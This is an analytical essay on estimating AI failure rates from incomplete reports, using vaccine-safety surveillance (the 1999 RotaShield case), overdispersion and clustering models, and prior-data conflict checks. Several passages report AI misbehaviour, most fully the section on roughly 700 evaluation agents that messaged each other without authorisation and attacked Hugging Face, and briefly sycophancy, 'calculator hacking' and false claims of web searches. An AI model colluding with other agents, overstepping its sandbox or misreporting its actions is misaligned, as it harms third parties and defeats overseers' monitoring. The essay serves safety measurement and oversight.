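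The Bayesian confidence propagation neural network, which Bate and colleagues introduced in 1998 for the World Health Organization's collection of reports, also pulls unstable ratios towards one. It expresses the result as a base-2 logarithm called the information component. With O observed and E expected reports, a later simplified version is

log₂[(O + ½)/(E + ½)]

The fraction in brackets is the mean of the gamma posterior under a Gamma(½, ½) prior. The prior reduces the ratio for the single report from 100 to 2.9, but the ratio for model A only from 3.14 to 3.06.

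Disproportionality methods cannot estimate an absolute failure rate or put an upper limit on one. The expected number of reports of failure j in model i is n_i λ_ij p_ij, where n_i is the model's exposure, λ_ij is the failure rate, and p_ij is the fraction of failures reported. If p_ij is the product of one factor for the model and another for the failure, then the exposures and both reporting factors cancel from the odds ratio of the four counts for any two models and two failures. The overall level of failure also cancels, so if model A began to fail three times as often in every way, each failure's share of its reports would stay the same.

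It can also give a false alarm if publicity makes people more likely to report a particular failure in a particular model, because the reporting fraction is then no longer a simple product. It can miss a real excess if one model accounts for most reports of a failure, because those reports raise the expected number for every other model.

### The rotavirus vaccine of 1998

On 31 August 1998, US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, the most common cause of severe gastroenteritis in young children. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) reports that in earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 control infants developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into another. The difference was not statistically significant. If the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would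 fall in the vaccinated group 39% of the time. But three of the five had occurred within about a week of a dose, so the label listed intussusception as a possible reaction and an official committee advised watching for it.

Later studies estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials would have produced one or two extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance.

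By 7 July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. Some cases would have occurred without the vaccine, so the CDC calculated how many to expect. In New York before the vaccine, the annual rate was 51 per 100,000 infants. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and one week after each dose adds up to about 29,000 infant-years. At the New York rate, about 15 cases would be expected in the week after a dose even if the vaccine had no effect. The reports included 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June.

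The reported count was below the number expected from chance. CDC described it as within the expected range, but noted that reporting was incomplete and that the true number might be substantially higher. The strength of the evidence depended on the fraction of cases reported to VAERS. If VAERS received 75% of cases, chance would produce 11 reports on average, which matched the observed count. If it received half, chance would produce about seven, and 11 or more would occur 12% of the time. If it received a fifth, chance would produce about three, and the probability of 11 or more would be about 1 in 4,000.

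The timing of the cases was evidence that depended less on the reporting fraction. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose. A constant reporting fraction reduces early and late counts in the same proportion, so it cannot create such a cluster. But the fraction was probably not constant, because a parent or doctor is more likely to suspect the vaccine if the child falls ill within a few days of a dose.

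CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004) compares reports after RotaShield with reports after other vaccines. VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines in the preceding eight years, then ten after RotaShield in less than six months. This comparison resembles a disproportionality analysis and has the weakness described above. The RotaShield label included a request for reports to VAERS, which may have made the reporting fraction higher for RotaShield than for earlier vaccines.

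The CDC looked for data that did not depend on voluntary reports. Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare organisation, searched its Northern California records and found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, compared with 45 among unvaccinated infants. Minnesota's hospital records showed a rate of 292 in the week after vaccination. Neither study was conclusive, because the Kaiser rate was based on one case and the Minnesota rate on three. On 16 July 1999, the CDC nevertheless recommended postponing vaccination until November. A pause would do little harm, because more data were due within months and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

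The larger studies confirmed the suspicion. CDC reports that one study compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, and found a 37-fold increase in risk three to seven days after the first dose (95% interval 13 to 110). Another followed 463,277 children and found a 30-fold increase (9 to 105). The manufacturer had already stopped distributing the vaccine in July, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, and recalled it in October.

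Reports of earlier cases kept arriving after the suspension. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of children who had fallen ill before mid-August. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001) counts 98 confirmed cases, 60 of them within a week of vaccination, compared with the 7 to 16 expected by chance. This count was incomplete but already too high for the vaccine to be harmless, so it was no longer necessary to estimate the reporting fraction, as it had been when the CDC had to decide in July.

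*Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) later estimated the reporting fraction by capture–recapture, matching VAERS cases from 19 states with cases from the two larger studies. If an independent search finds B cases and m of them are also in the voluntary reports, the reporting fraction is about m/B. Together, the sources contained 84 cases, 35 of which matched, and the estimated fraction was 47%. Treated as two lists, these figures imply about 45 cases in VAERS and 74 in the studies, so the estimated total is 45 × 74/35, or about 95, including 11 that no source had found. If hospitals that kept good records were also more likely to report, the lists would overlap more than independent lists would, and 47% would be too high.

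Applying a reporting fraction of 47% in July would have led the CDC to underestimate the number of cases, even if that fraction was correct for the final count. Dividing the 15 reports received by then by 0.47 gives 32 cases, while dividing the final 98 gives more than 200. Vaccination had largely stopped by mid-July, so most of the difference came from late reports rather than new cases. If 47% is right for the final count, the reporting fraction in July was roughly 7%.

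A higher estimate doesn't always lead to withdrawal. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* describes two later vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, whose trials were too small to detect an increase in the risk of intussusception below 1 in 10,000. Studies after their introduction found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because their benefits outweighed this risk.

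### AI incident databases and reporting duties

The nearest public equivalents of VAERS for AI are databases built mainly from news stories, and their contents depend heavily on how their editors or software find incidents. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's automated news monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Removing duplicates may explain some of the difference, but an analyst who used only one source could reach a very different count.

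Mandatory reports on self-driving cars offer a rare way to check how many incidents a database misses. Companies that test these cars on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days and disclose each year how far the cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database contained at most four self-driving incidents a month, while California received up to 22 collision reports a month. The database had no self-driving incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month.

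The monthly counts of database entries and collisions had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant relationship. If the database recorded a constant share of collisions, the two series should rise and fall together, apart from chance variation. That variation is large with so few incidents, and the database also covers cars outside California, so the low correlation does not measure how much the reporting fraction varied. It does show that a month without a database entry is very weak evidence of how many collisions occurred.

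Company disclosures fill few of the gaps. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents with US securities filings and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them in those filings. This is not a reporting fraction for all AI failures, since the incidents were already public and the filings are meant for investors. Vaccine makers, by contrast, must report every adverse event they hear about to VAERS.

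Legal duties to report AI failures are much narrower. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the position as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report them to the EU AI Office. An amending law has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to only a few developers and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports.

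An everyday failure, such as a chatbot claiming to have searched the web when it hasn't, will usually fall outside both laws, so the official channels' reporting fraction for such failures is close to zero. The EU rules also require providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules specify no method for analysing the data.

### What carries over to AI

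The structured reports used in drug safety are worth copying for AI failures. Each of the first 15 RotaShield reports gave the child's age, the number of doses and the days from dose to first symptoms, so the CDC could see that cases clustered in the first week after a dose. A useful report of an AI failure would describe a single failure and give the model version, the date, the product and any tools in use. The AI Incident Database mixes individual cases with reports that cover many people. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots that encouraged self-harm in 2025, they found 12 entries representing between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six entries described individual cases, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts.

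A developer can also use active surveillance to estimate what fraction of failures users report, as the matched studies did for adverse events in VAERS. If users had complained about four of 20 failures found in a random sample of its traffic, the developer could estimate that users report about 20% of all failures. Planted failures can't replace this sample, because no real user decides whether to complain about them.

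AI developers have two advantages over drug regulators. They know the exposure from their own logs, while the CDC had to estimate how many of the distributed doses infants had received. They also don't need to estimate background cases if they define a failure by what the model wrote. They do need that estimate if they count harm to users, since some people who use chatbots would have harmed themselves anyway.

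Drug-safety surveillance also relies on prescribing doctors, who know what the patient took, can often recognise a reaction and have professional reasons to report it. Chatbot users have no one in this role, and the developer may never learn what happened after a conversation ended.

Models also change faster than analysts can measure reporting fractions. A vaccine's composition stays the same while researchers spend years matching records, but the deployment-simulation study covered four GPT-5 releases in less than eight months. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report, and a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021. When delays last several months, reports about one model could arrive after a newer model has replaced it, and an analyst who assigned them to the newer model would overstate its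 failure rate.

Outside investigators also have less access to records of AI failures than to medical records. Kaiser Permanente and Minnesota's health department could test the suspicion about RotaShield without the manufacturer's permission, because hospitals held the medical records. The conversations that would reveal unreported AI failures are mostly in the developer's logs. Unless the developer lets an independent reviewer sample those logs at random, outsiders have to trust its estimate of the reporting fraction.

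## Failures that arrive in clusters

AI failures tend to cluster, whereas drug regulators can usually treat cases as independent events, because one child's reaction to a vaccine does not make a reaction in the next child more likely. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. Users also share working exploits. A single update changes every conversation from the moment it goes live, as OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o did in April 2025. Agents that can communicate may also adopt a harmful plan from one another.

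The Poisson formula assumes that failures are independent, so it is overconfident when they come in bursts. Suppose the developer in the running example detects every failure and counts 30 in the first million conversations. The Poisson update gives a mean of 26.7 per million, with a 90% range of 19 to 35. Reviewers then find that 27 of the 30 came from one prompt that users had copied from a forum. The formula counted those 27 as separate pieces of evidence about the failure rate, although they are closer to one. The next million conversations could bring as few as 3 failures or as many as 300, a much wider spread than the formula implies.

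Statisticians call such excess variation overdispersion and measure it by F, the ratio of a count's variance to its mean. For a Poisson count, F is 1. If F is 10, k failures carry about as much information about the rate as k/10 independent ones. This number, k/F, is the effective number of events. A quick correction divides both the count and the exposure by F before updating:

posterior for λ ≈ Gamma(s + k/F, r + n/F)

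With F = 10, the 30 failures in a million conversations count as three in 100,000. The posterior is Gamma(5, 0.3), with a mean of 16.7 per million and a 90% range of 6.6 to 31. The forecast of 10 per million, which the Poisson update had nearly ruled out, remains plausible after this correction. The developer still has to find F, which depends on how the clusters arise.

### Three models of clustering

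In the simplest model, the failure rate varies from one period to the next, perhaps because the mix of users changes. If the expected count for a period follows a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape θ, the count has a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + μ²/θ and variance-to-mean ratio F = 1 + μ/θ. The standard deviation of the rate is its mean divided by √θ, so a smaller dispersion parameter θ means a more variable rate.

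Thinning a negative binomial count lowers the mean from μ to μp but leaves θ unchanged, as Stoner and colleagues note. A developer can therefore learn how much the true failure rate varies without knowing the detection probability p, provided p stays constant. If weekly detected counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 30, θ is 5 and the rate varies by about 45% from week to week. If monitoring catches half of all failures, the true counts have a mean of 20 and a variance of 100, and θ is again 5. This is a case of a general property in *Characterization of count data distributions involving additivity and binomial subsampling* (2007), which is that subtracting the mean of any count from its variance and dividing by the square of the mean gives the same result before and after thinning.

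The compound Poisson model describes outbreaks of different sizes. Clusters start independently at a constant rate, and each contains a random number of failures, M. Then

F = (mean of M²) / (mean of M)

which is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen failure belongs to. Suppose nine clusters in ten are single failures and the tenth contains 50. The average cluster has 5.9 failures, but F is 42.5, because 85% of all failures belong to the large clusters. Fifty-nine failures then carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

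The distribution of the counts alone may not show which of these two models is right. *Imperfect molecular detection can renormalize apparent kinetic rates* (Zabaikina and Grima, 2025) discusses genes that produce molecules in random bursts at a constant rate, and those molecule counts also settle into a negative binomial distribution. To tell the models apart, a developer can look at the failures themselves, since failures in the same outbreak usually share something, such as a prompt or a date.

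In the Hawkes process, failures trigger more failures, as when a user posts an exploit and others try it. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, describe it as a family tree in which "mother" events occur independently at a constant rate. Each event has a Poisson number of "daughters" with mean h, the branching ratio, and the daughters can have daughters too. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes that h is also the share of events that earlier events triggered. If h is below 1, every family dies out, and the average family size is 1 + h + h² + …, or 1/(1 − h). If h is above 1, a family may grow without limit.

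Over periods much longer than a family lasts, the variance-to-mean ratio is

F = 1/(1 − h)²

| Branching ratio h | Average cluster size | F | Effective number of events in 700 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 175 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 1.75 |

At h = 0.9, 700 failures form about 70 clusters but carry only as much information as 7 independent failures, because the clusters vary so much in size. More than half of the clusters contain one or two failures. About 2% contain more than 100 and together hold about a third of all failures. An estimate of the rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the largest clusters happened to start during the period.

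### How imperfect detection hides clusters

If monitoring catches each failure independently with probability p, the detected counts have a variance-to-mean ratio of

1 + p(F − 1)

Zabaikina and Grima derive this result for molecules in cells, as does *Dynamic competition between transcription initiation and repression* (2015). As p falls, the ratio approaches 1 and the detected failures look independent. The table applies the formula to 700 failures with h = 0.9. Its fourth column gives the branching ratio a developer would infer by assuming the detected counts are complete.

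| Detection probability p | Failures detected | Variance-to-mean ratio | Apparent h | Effective number of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 100 | 0.90 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 50.5 | 0.86 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 20.8 | 0.78 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 5.95 | 0.59 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 1.99 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

When p is known, poor detection loses surprisingly little information here. The effective number falls only from 7 to 5.9 when monitoring catches one failure in twenty instead of all of them, because the scarcity of large clusters limits precision in both cases. But a developer who treated the 35 detected failures as independent would claim six times as much evidence as it had.

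Seismologists have the same problem with aftershocks. If a small earthquake triggers a larger one and only the larger one is catalogued, it seems to have happened by itself. *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity*, by Sornette and Werner, describes a model in which 55% of catalogued earthquakes can appear to be aftershocks when the true share is 75%. *Revisiting Seismicity Criticality* (2024) argues that missing events and limited observation periods may have biased all published estimates of the branching ratio. It cites as examples two global studies that left out earthquakes below magnitude 5 and found ratios far below 1.

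Clustering can also help detection, because investigators who confirm one failure often search for others like it. If one detected failure exposes its whole cluster, the chance of finding a cluster of m failures is

1 − (1 − p)^m

At p = 0.05, the chance of detecting at least one failure is 5% for a single failure, 40% for a cluster of 10 and 92% for a cluster of 50. In the earlier example, with one cluster of 50 for every nine single failures, investigators would find 79% of all failures, and dividing their count by 0.05 would overstate the total about sixteenfold. They would still miss 95% of the single failures, so the developer needs a separate detection probability for each cluster size.

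The formula assumes that monitoring catches each failure in the cluster independently. But copies of the same failure look alike, so a grader that misses one may miss all of them. If the grader always catches either every copy or none, the chance of finding a cluster of 50 is 5%, the same as for a single failure.

A period with no detected failures limits only the rate at which clusters start. In the running example, a failure rate of 10 per million with h = 0.9 means one new cluster per million conversations. Even perfect monitoring would then record no failures in a million conversations 37% of the time, compared with 1 in 22,000 for independent failures. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of three clusters per million, or 30 failures per million at ten failures per cluster. A period without failures doesn't show how large a cluster would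 have been, so the developer has to estimate the size from other evidence.

### One failure or 700?

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. About 1,200 exchanged messages without authorisation, more than 50 of them within a few hours of the first message. About 700 joined the attack. One or two agents were previously thought to have been involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents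 attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The incident counts as one event when estimating how often an evaluation of this kind leads to an attack. A repeat of the evaluation might produce no attack at all, or a much larger one, so treating each agent as an independent trial would overstate the precision of the estimate. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, for example, the share that joined would be 2.3%, and the formula for independent trials would give a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points. The number that joined, 700, does matter for estimating the damage, because that many agents can do far more than one. An agent's chance of joining once it had found the others can be estimated as 700 out of 1,200, or 58%, but those 1,200 decisions were not independent either.

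The agents also had much in common before they made contact. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents involved also ran on the same model. In a summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to one internal model.

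The incident therefore combined a shared cause with agents influencing one another, and none of the three models fits it well. The Hawkes process comes closest, but it assumes an unlimited supply of potential participants, whereas the number of agents running at any time limited this cluster. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many runs ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The branching ratio may well have been above 1 at first, in which case the formula for F does not apply. The effective number of 7 for a count of 700 therefore only illustrates the formula at h = 0.9, and the effective number for this incident is probably nearer to 1.

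The incident also shows that investigators can detect part of a cluster without finding the rest. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and says that an internal team noticed such activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to the agents' messages but decided not to stop the evaluation. Investigators uncovered the wider activity only after another alert on 19 July, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^m applies only once someone recognises that a detected failure belongs to a cluster. The count of 700 may be slightly low because the investigators' data did not capture all of the activity.

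### Variation within a release

Failure rates also drift in ordinary use. In OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, Williams and colleagues found that the median category varied more within a release than between releases, but the reverse was true above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes occurred between releases. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use.

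Some of the variation within releases is probably chance. The study sampled about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if evenly spread. At the model's harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 responses, a week would contain about 15 cases. Poisson variation alone would typically give the highest of seven such weeks about twice as many cases as the lowest. A week would contain only one or two cases of self-harm content.

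When the true failure rate drifts, even a large sample from a short period can estimate its long-run average poorly. GPT-5.4's observed rate of harassment implies about 440 cases in 700,000 responses, which gives a Poisson standard error of 5%. But the sample covered only two weeks. If the true rate varied by 30% from week to week, the estimate of its long-run average would have an error of about 21%, however many conversations were sampled in those two weeks. Sampling the same number of conversations over ten weeks would reduce the error to about 11%. For forecasts of the next release, which need the current rate rather than the average, Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent traffic.

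### Choosing the unit and checking for overdispersion

A developer should count failures in units that are close to independent, which usually means grouping those that share a cause, such as a prompt, an exploit, an update or a coordinated group of agents. Jiao and colleagues define an AI incident as "a discrete event or episode" and exclude duplicates, but they still list the lack of independence between incidents on the same platform as a threat to their findings' validity.

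The developer should record the size of each cluster as well as the number of clusters, because the failure rate λ is the rate of new clusters multiplied by their average size. The developer should also set the rule for grouping failures before seeing the data, because a company that wants a low count has an incentive to call 700 failures one incident, and a critic has an incentive to count them separately.

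Grouping will miss some connections, so the developer should also check the counts for overdispersion. Suppose it detects 2, 4, 3, 1, 14, 3, 2 and 3 failures in eight weeks of equal exposure. The mean is 4 and the variance is 17.1, so F is about 4.3. A standard test divides the sum of the squared deviations from the mean by the mean, which gives 30. For independent failures at a constant rate, this statistic should be about 7, one less than the number of weeks, and would reach 30 about once in 10,000 times. Dividing the 32 failures by F shows that they carry about as much information as 7.5 independent ones.

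Passing the test is weak evidence of independence when monitoring misses most failures. If the true counts had a variance-to-mean ratio of F = 20 and monitoring caught one failure in twenty, the detected counts would have a ratio of only 1.95, and eight weeks of data would pass the test at the 5% level more than half the time.

Eight weeks of data also leave F very uncertain. If the weekly counts were roughly normal, the 95% interval for F in this example would run from about 1.9 to 18. Across that interval, the branching ratio h = 1 − 1/√F rises from 0.27 to 0.76 and the effective number of events falls from 17 to fewer than 2. Clustered counts have longer tails than a normal distribution, so the real uncertainty is greater.

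Short records tend to make h look too low. At h = 0.9, a record of 20 clusters contains about 200 failures on average, but there is a 70% chance that no cluster has more than 100 failures. The developer would then underestimate F because it had not yet seen the clusters that contribute most to F.

Hardiman and Bouchaud show that their formula underestimates h unless the counting periods are much longer than the clusters, but longer periods leave fewer counts from which to calculate the variance. For price changes in US stock-index futures in 2010, their estimate of h rose towards 1 as they lengthened the periods, while an earlier analysis by others had put it at about 0.65. Long periods also include slow changes in the rate, which raise the estimate even though they aren't triggering. A developer that counts by day will miss an exploit that spreads over a month, but switching to monthly counts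 may lead it to mistake a seasonal change in use for contagion.

The developer can treat F as unknown, like p, and give it a prior based on other categories of failure or earlier models. Without such records, it can repeat the update for several values of F. For the 30 failures in the running example, F = 3 gives a mean of 22.5 per million and F = 30 gives 12.9, compared with 26.7 under the Poisson formula.

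## When counts contradict the pre-release estimate, and how many it takes to overturn it

Even after allowing for clusters, a developer may detect far more or far fewer failures than it expected from its pre-release estimate. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, call this a prior-data conflict when the prior puts most of its probability on parameter values that make the observed data surprising. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal such a conflict, because it produces a posterior whether or not the prior and the count agree.

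### How surprising the count was

Before release, the priors for λ and p imply a probability for every possible detected count, called the prior predictive distribution. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed checking the observed data against this distribution. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, illustrates the check with ten trials and a prior that puts the chance of success at about 0.2, with the weight of 20 earlier trials. Three successes are unremarkable, because outcomes no more probable than that have a total probability of 42%. For eight successes, that total is 0.13%, and the posterior mean is 0.4, which is close to neither the prior's 0.2 nor the observed 0.8.

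In the running example, if p is known, the probability of detecting at least k failures is

(1 − q)^k (1 + kq), where q = 0.2/(0.2 + np)

With a uniform prior on p, it is (1 − q)^k, where q = 0.2/(0.2 + n). For the first million conversations, these formulas give:

| Knowledge of detection | Expected count | Lowest count with less than a 5% chance of being reached | Chance of detecting none |
|---|---|---|---|
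| p = 1 | 10 | 26 | 2.8% |
| p = 0.2 | 2 | 7 | 25% |
| Uniform prior on p | 5 | 17 | 17% |

A count of ten conflicts with the forecast if the developer knows that monitoring catches one failure in five, but not if they know it catches every failure. With a uniform prior on p, the developer can tell from a surprising count that something is wrong with their beliefs about the detected rate λp, but not whether the mistake is about λ or p.

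Evans and Moshonov measure surprise as Box did, by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. This can miss a suspiciously low count. With a uniform prior on p, zero is always the most probable single count, so by their measure it is never surprising, but the chance of detecting nothing is 2% for ten million conversations and 0.2% for a hundred million. A developer worried about broken monitoring should instead calculate the probability of a count that low.

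A surprising count can also mean that failures are not independent, and Evans and Moshonov advise checking the model of the data before blaming the prior. They prove that the two checks use separate parts of the data. Once the total is fixed, the spread of failures across weeks does not depend on the prior, so the spread can test the Poisson assumption and the total can then test the forecast. In the example where 27 of the 30 failures came from one copied prompt, a count that high had a 2.5% chance under the prior, assuming perfect detection. If the variance-to-mean ratio is 10, the count is only as informative as three failures in 100,000 conversations, which had an 11% chance, so it no longer conflicts with the prior.

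Some conflicts make no difference to a decision. Evans and Moshonov suggest repeating the update with an uninformative prior and seeing whether the conclusion changes enough to matter. If all 30 failures were independent, the running prior would give a 93% probability that λ is above 20 per million, and a flat prior on λ would give 99%, so a developer whose threshold for action is 20 per million would act under either prior.

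When detection is imperfect, collecting enough data makes the prior's influence negligible only if the developer knows the detection probability p, because counts alone don't change the prior estimate of the rate of missed failures.

Evans and Moshonov argue that it is informative to know that a prior conflicts with the data, even for people who regard the prior as a statement of personal belief and need not abandon it after a surprising result. They consider this especially informative when others will use the analysis. Their argument applies with some force to a company's safety estimate, because regulators and users have to rely on it without sharing the company's beliefs.

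### OpenAI's largest miss

The largest error in OpenAI's deployment-simulation study was in forecasting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator, which the paper calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2.

For example, if we treat the forecast as 3.5 failures in 200,000 responses (three failures plus the half added by smoothing), the prior is Gamma(3.5, 2) in units of 100,000 responses. If the same graders then find 35 failures in 100,000 deployment responses, the posterior is Gamma(38.5, 3), with a mean of 12.8 and a 90% range of 9.6 to 16.4. Both the forecast and the observed rate lie well outside that range. Under this prior, the chance of 35 or more failures was about 2 in 10¹⁴.

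More data would correct the estimate slowly. At the same observed rate, the estimate would rise to 27.8 after 700,000 responses and come within 10% of 35.2 after about 1.7 million.

The prior is too narrow because it allows only for sampling error. If the developer also allows for transport error by giving the prior the weight of only two failures, like the running prior, and keeps its mean at 1.75, the estimate after 100,000 responses rises to about 17. The failed forecast still pulls this estimate away from the count, which may well be right.

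### Priors that lose weight in a conflict

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they reuse control-group data from old trials in a new one. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, build the prior as a mixture of distributions, one of which can be vague. The developer could give 90% of the weight to its forecast, Gamma(3.5, 2), and 10% to the much broader Gamma(1, 0.1), which has a mean of 10 per 100,000. Each part then updates in the usual way, and its weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the observed count. Here are the results for different numbers of failures in 100,000 responses:

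| Failures found | Mean without the vague part | Weight left on the forecast | Mean with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 96% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 85% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 41% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 13% | 9.3 |
| 35 | 12.8 | 0% | 32.7 |

The initial weights hardly matter at 35 failures, because that count is hundreds of billions of times more probable under the vague part of the prior than under the forecast. They do matter when the conflict is moderate. If the vague part starts with 1% of the weight instead of 10%, the forecast still has 62% after ten failures.

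Making the vague part vaguer can make the forecast harder to overturn. If the vague part has a mean of 1,000 per 100,000 instead of 10, it spreads its probability over so many high counts that it gives little to any one of them, and ten failures would leave 84% of the weight on the forecast. The vague part should cover only the rates that the developer considers possible if the forecast is wrong.

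A **power prior** multiplies the weight of the old evidence by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.1, the forecast counts as 0.35 failures in 20,000 responses. The quarter weight given earlier to planted failures was also a power prior. In a **heavy-tailed prior**, the probability of extreme values falls off slowly, so a large enough count can override the prior's centre. The table's example is a Student t distribution for the logarithm of the rate, with four degrees of freedom and roughly the same centre and scale as the logarithm of the gamma forecast.

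| Prior | Mean after 2 failures | Standard deviation | Mean after 35 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma forecast at full weight | 1.8 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Power prior, factor 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Mixture, 10% vague | 1.9 | 0.8 | 32.7 |
| Student t on the log rate | 1.8 | 0.9 | 33.6 |

The power prior handles the miss fairly well, but it also discards nine-tenths of the information in a forecast that turned out to be right, so its standard deviation is the largest. A modified version treats the discount factor as unknown and estimates it from how well the old and new data agree. In *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues compare this version with the mixture approach and the commensurate prior, a related method. For a developer with simple counts, the mixture is probably the easiest to use, because each part is still updated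 with two additions. The software that Weber, Li and colleagues describe in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* handles Poisson counts.

OpenAI's record supports heavy-tailed forecast errors. Across the 19 categories other than calculator hacking, the log ratios of observed to forecast rates had a standard deviation of 0.51. Calculator hacking's log ratio was about 5.5 standard deviations above their mean. An error that large would occur about once in 40 million forecasts under a normal distribution, and about once in 370 under a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale. This one miss is strong evidence against the normal distribution, but it can't establish which distribution is right.

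Critics can object that these priors discard good evidence too readily, since a forecast may rest on hundreds of thousands of simulated conversations and one bad week should not erase it. *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, a guide from Novartis's research arm, NIBR, partly answers this objection. It describes conflict as a continuum of "prior–data tension" and recommends priors that discard more of the old data as the tension grows. The mixture does this, keeping nearly all of the forecast's weight after two failures and most of it after five. The ordinary gamma prior is not neutral either, because it retains a forecast even when the data have made it almost impossible.

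That reply does not cover conflicts with other causes. The mixture above has only one alternative to the forecast, a different failure rate, so it treats every surprising count as evidence against the forecast. If a misconfigured grader had flagged 35 acceptable responses as failures, the mixture would have rejected an accurate forecast. The developer can reduce this risk by adding alternatives for the other causes, as with the earlier 5% chance of disconnected monitoring.

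Choosing a broader prior only after seeing the count is harder to defend. Evans and Moshonov think simple changes made to avoid a conflict are hard to justify scientifically. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes an approach by Evans and Jang in which the analyst prepares a hierarchy of priors before seeing the data, then moves up the hierarchy until the conflict disappears. A developer could publish such a hierarchy with its forecast.

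### Finding the cause

A conflict tells the developer to look for a mistake but not where to look. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* points out that priors, the assumed form of the likelihood and other assumptions can each conflict with the data or with one another. For a failure count, the likely causes predict different results from further tests:

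| Possible cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The simulation differed from the real product | Replaying conversations from the new deployment still gives a rate far from the observed one |
| People use the model differently | With the model and the simulation unchanged, new conversations give a different rate from old ones |
| Detection has changed | The monitoring now catches a different share of a stored set of known failures |
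| Many detections are false alarms | Reviewers reject many of the flagged conversations |
| A cluster inflated the count | Most failures share a prompt, a date or an update |
| The simulation was too small | A larger run under the same conditions moves towards the observed rate |

Williams and colleagues made the comparisons in the first two rows. For their original forecast, they replayed GPT-5.2 conversations with GPT-5.4. After release, they did the same with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment, so any remaining gap from the observed rate reflected differences between the simulation and the product. Comparing the two simulations isolated the effect of the change in conversations.

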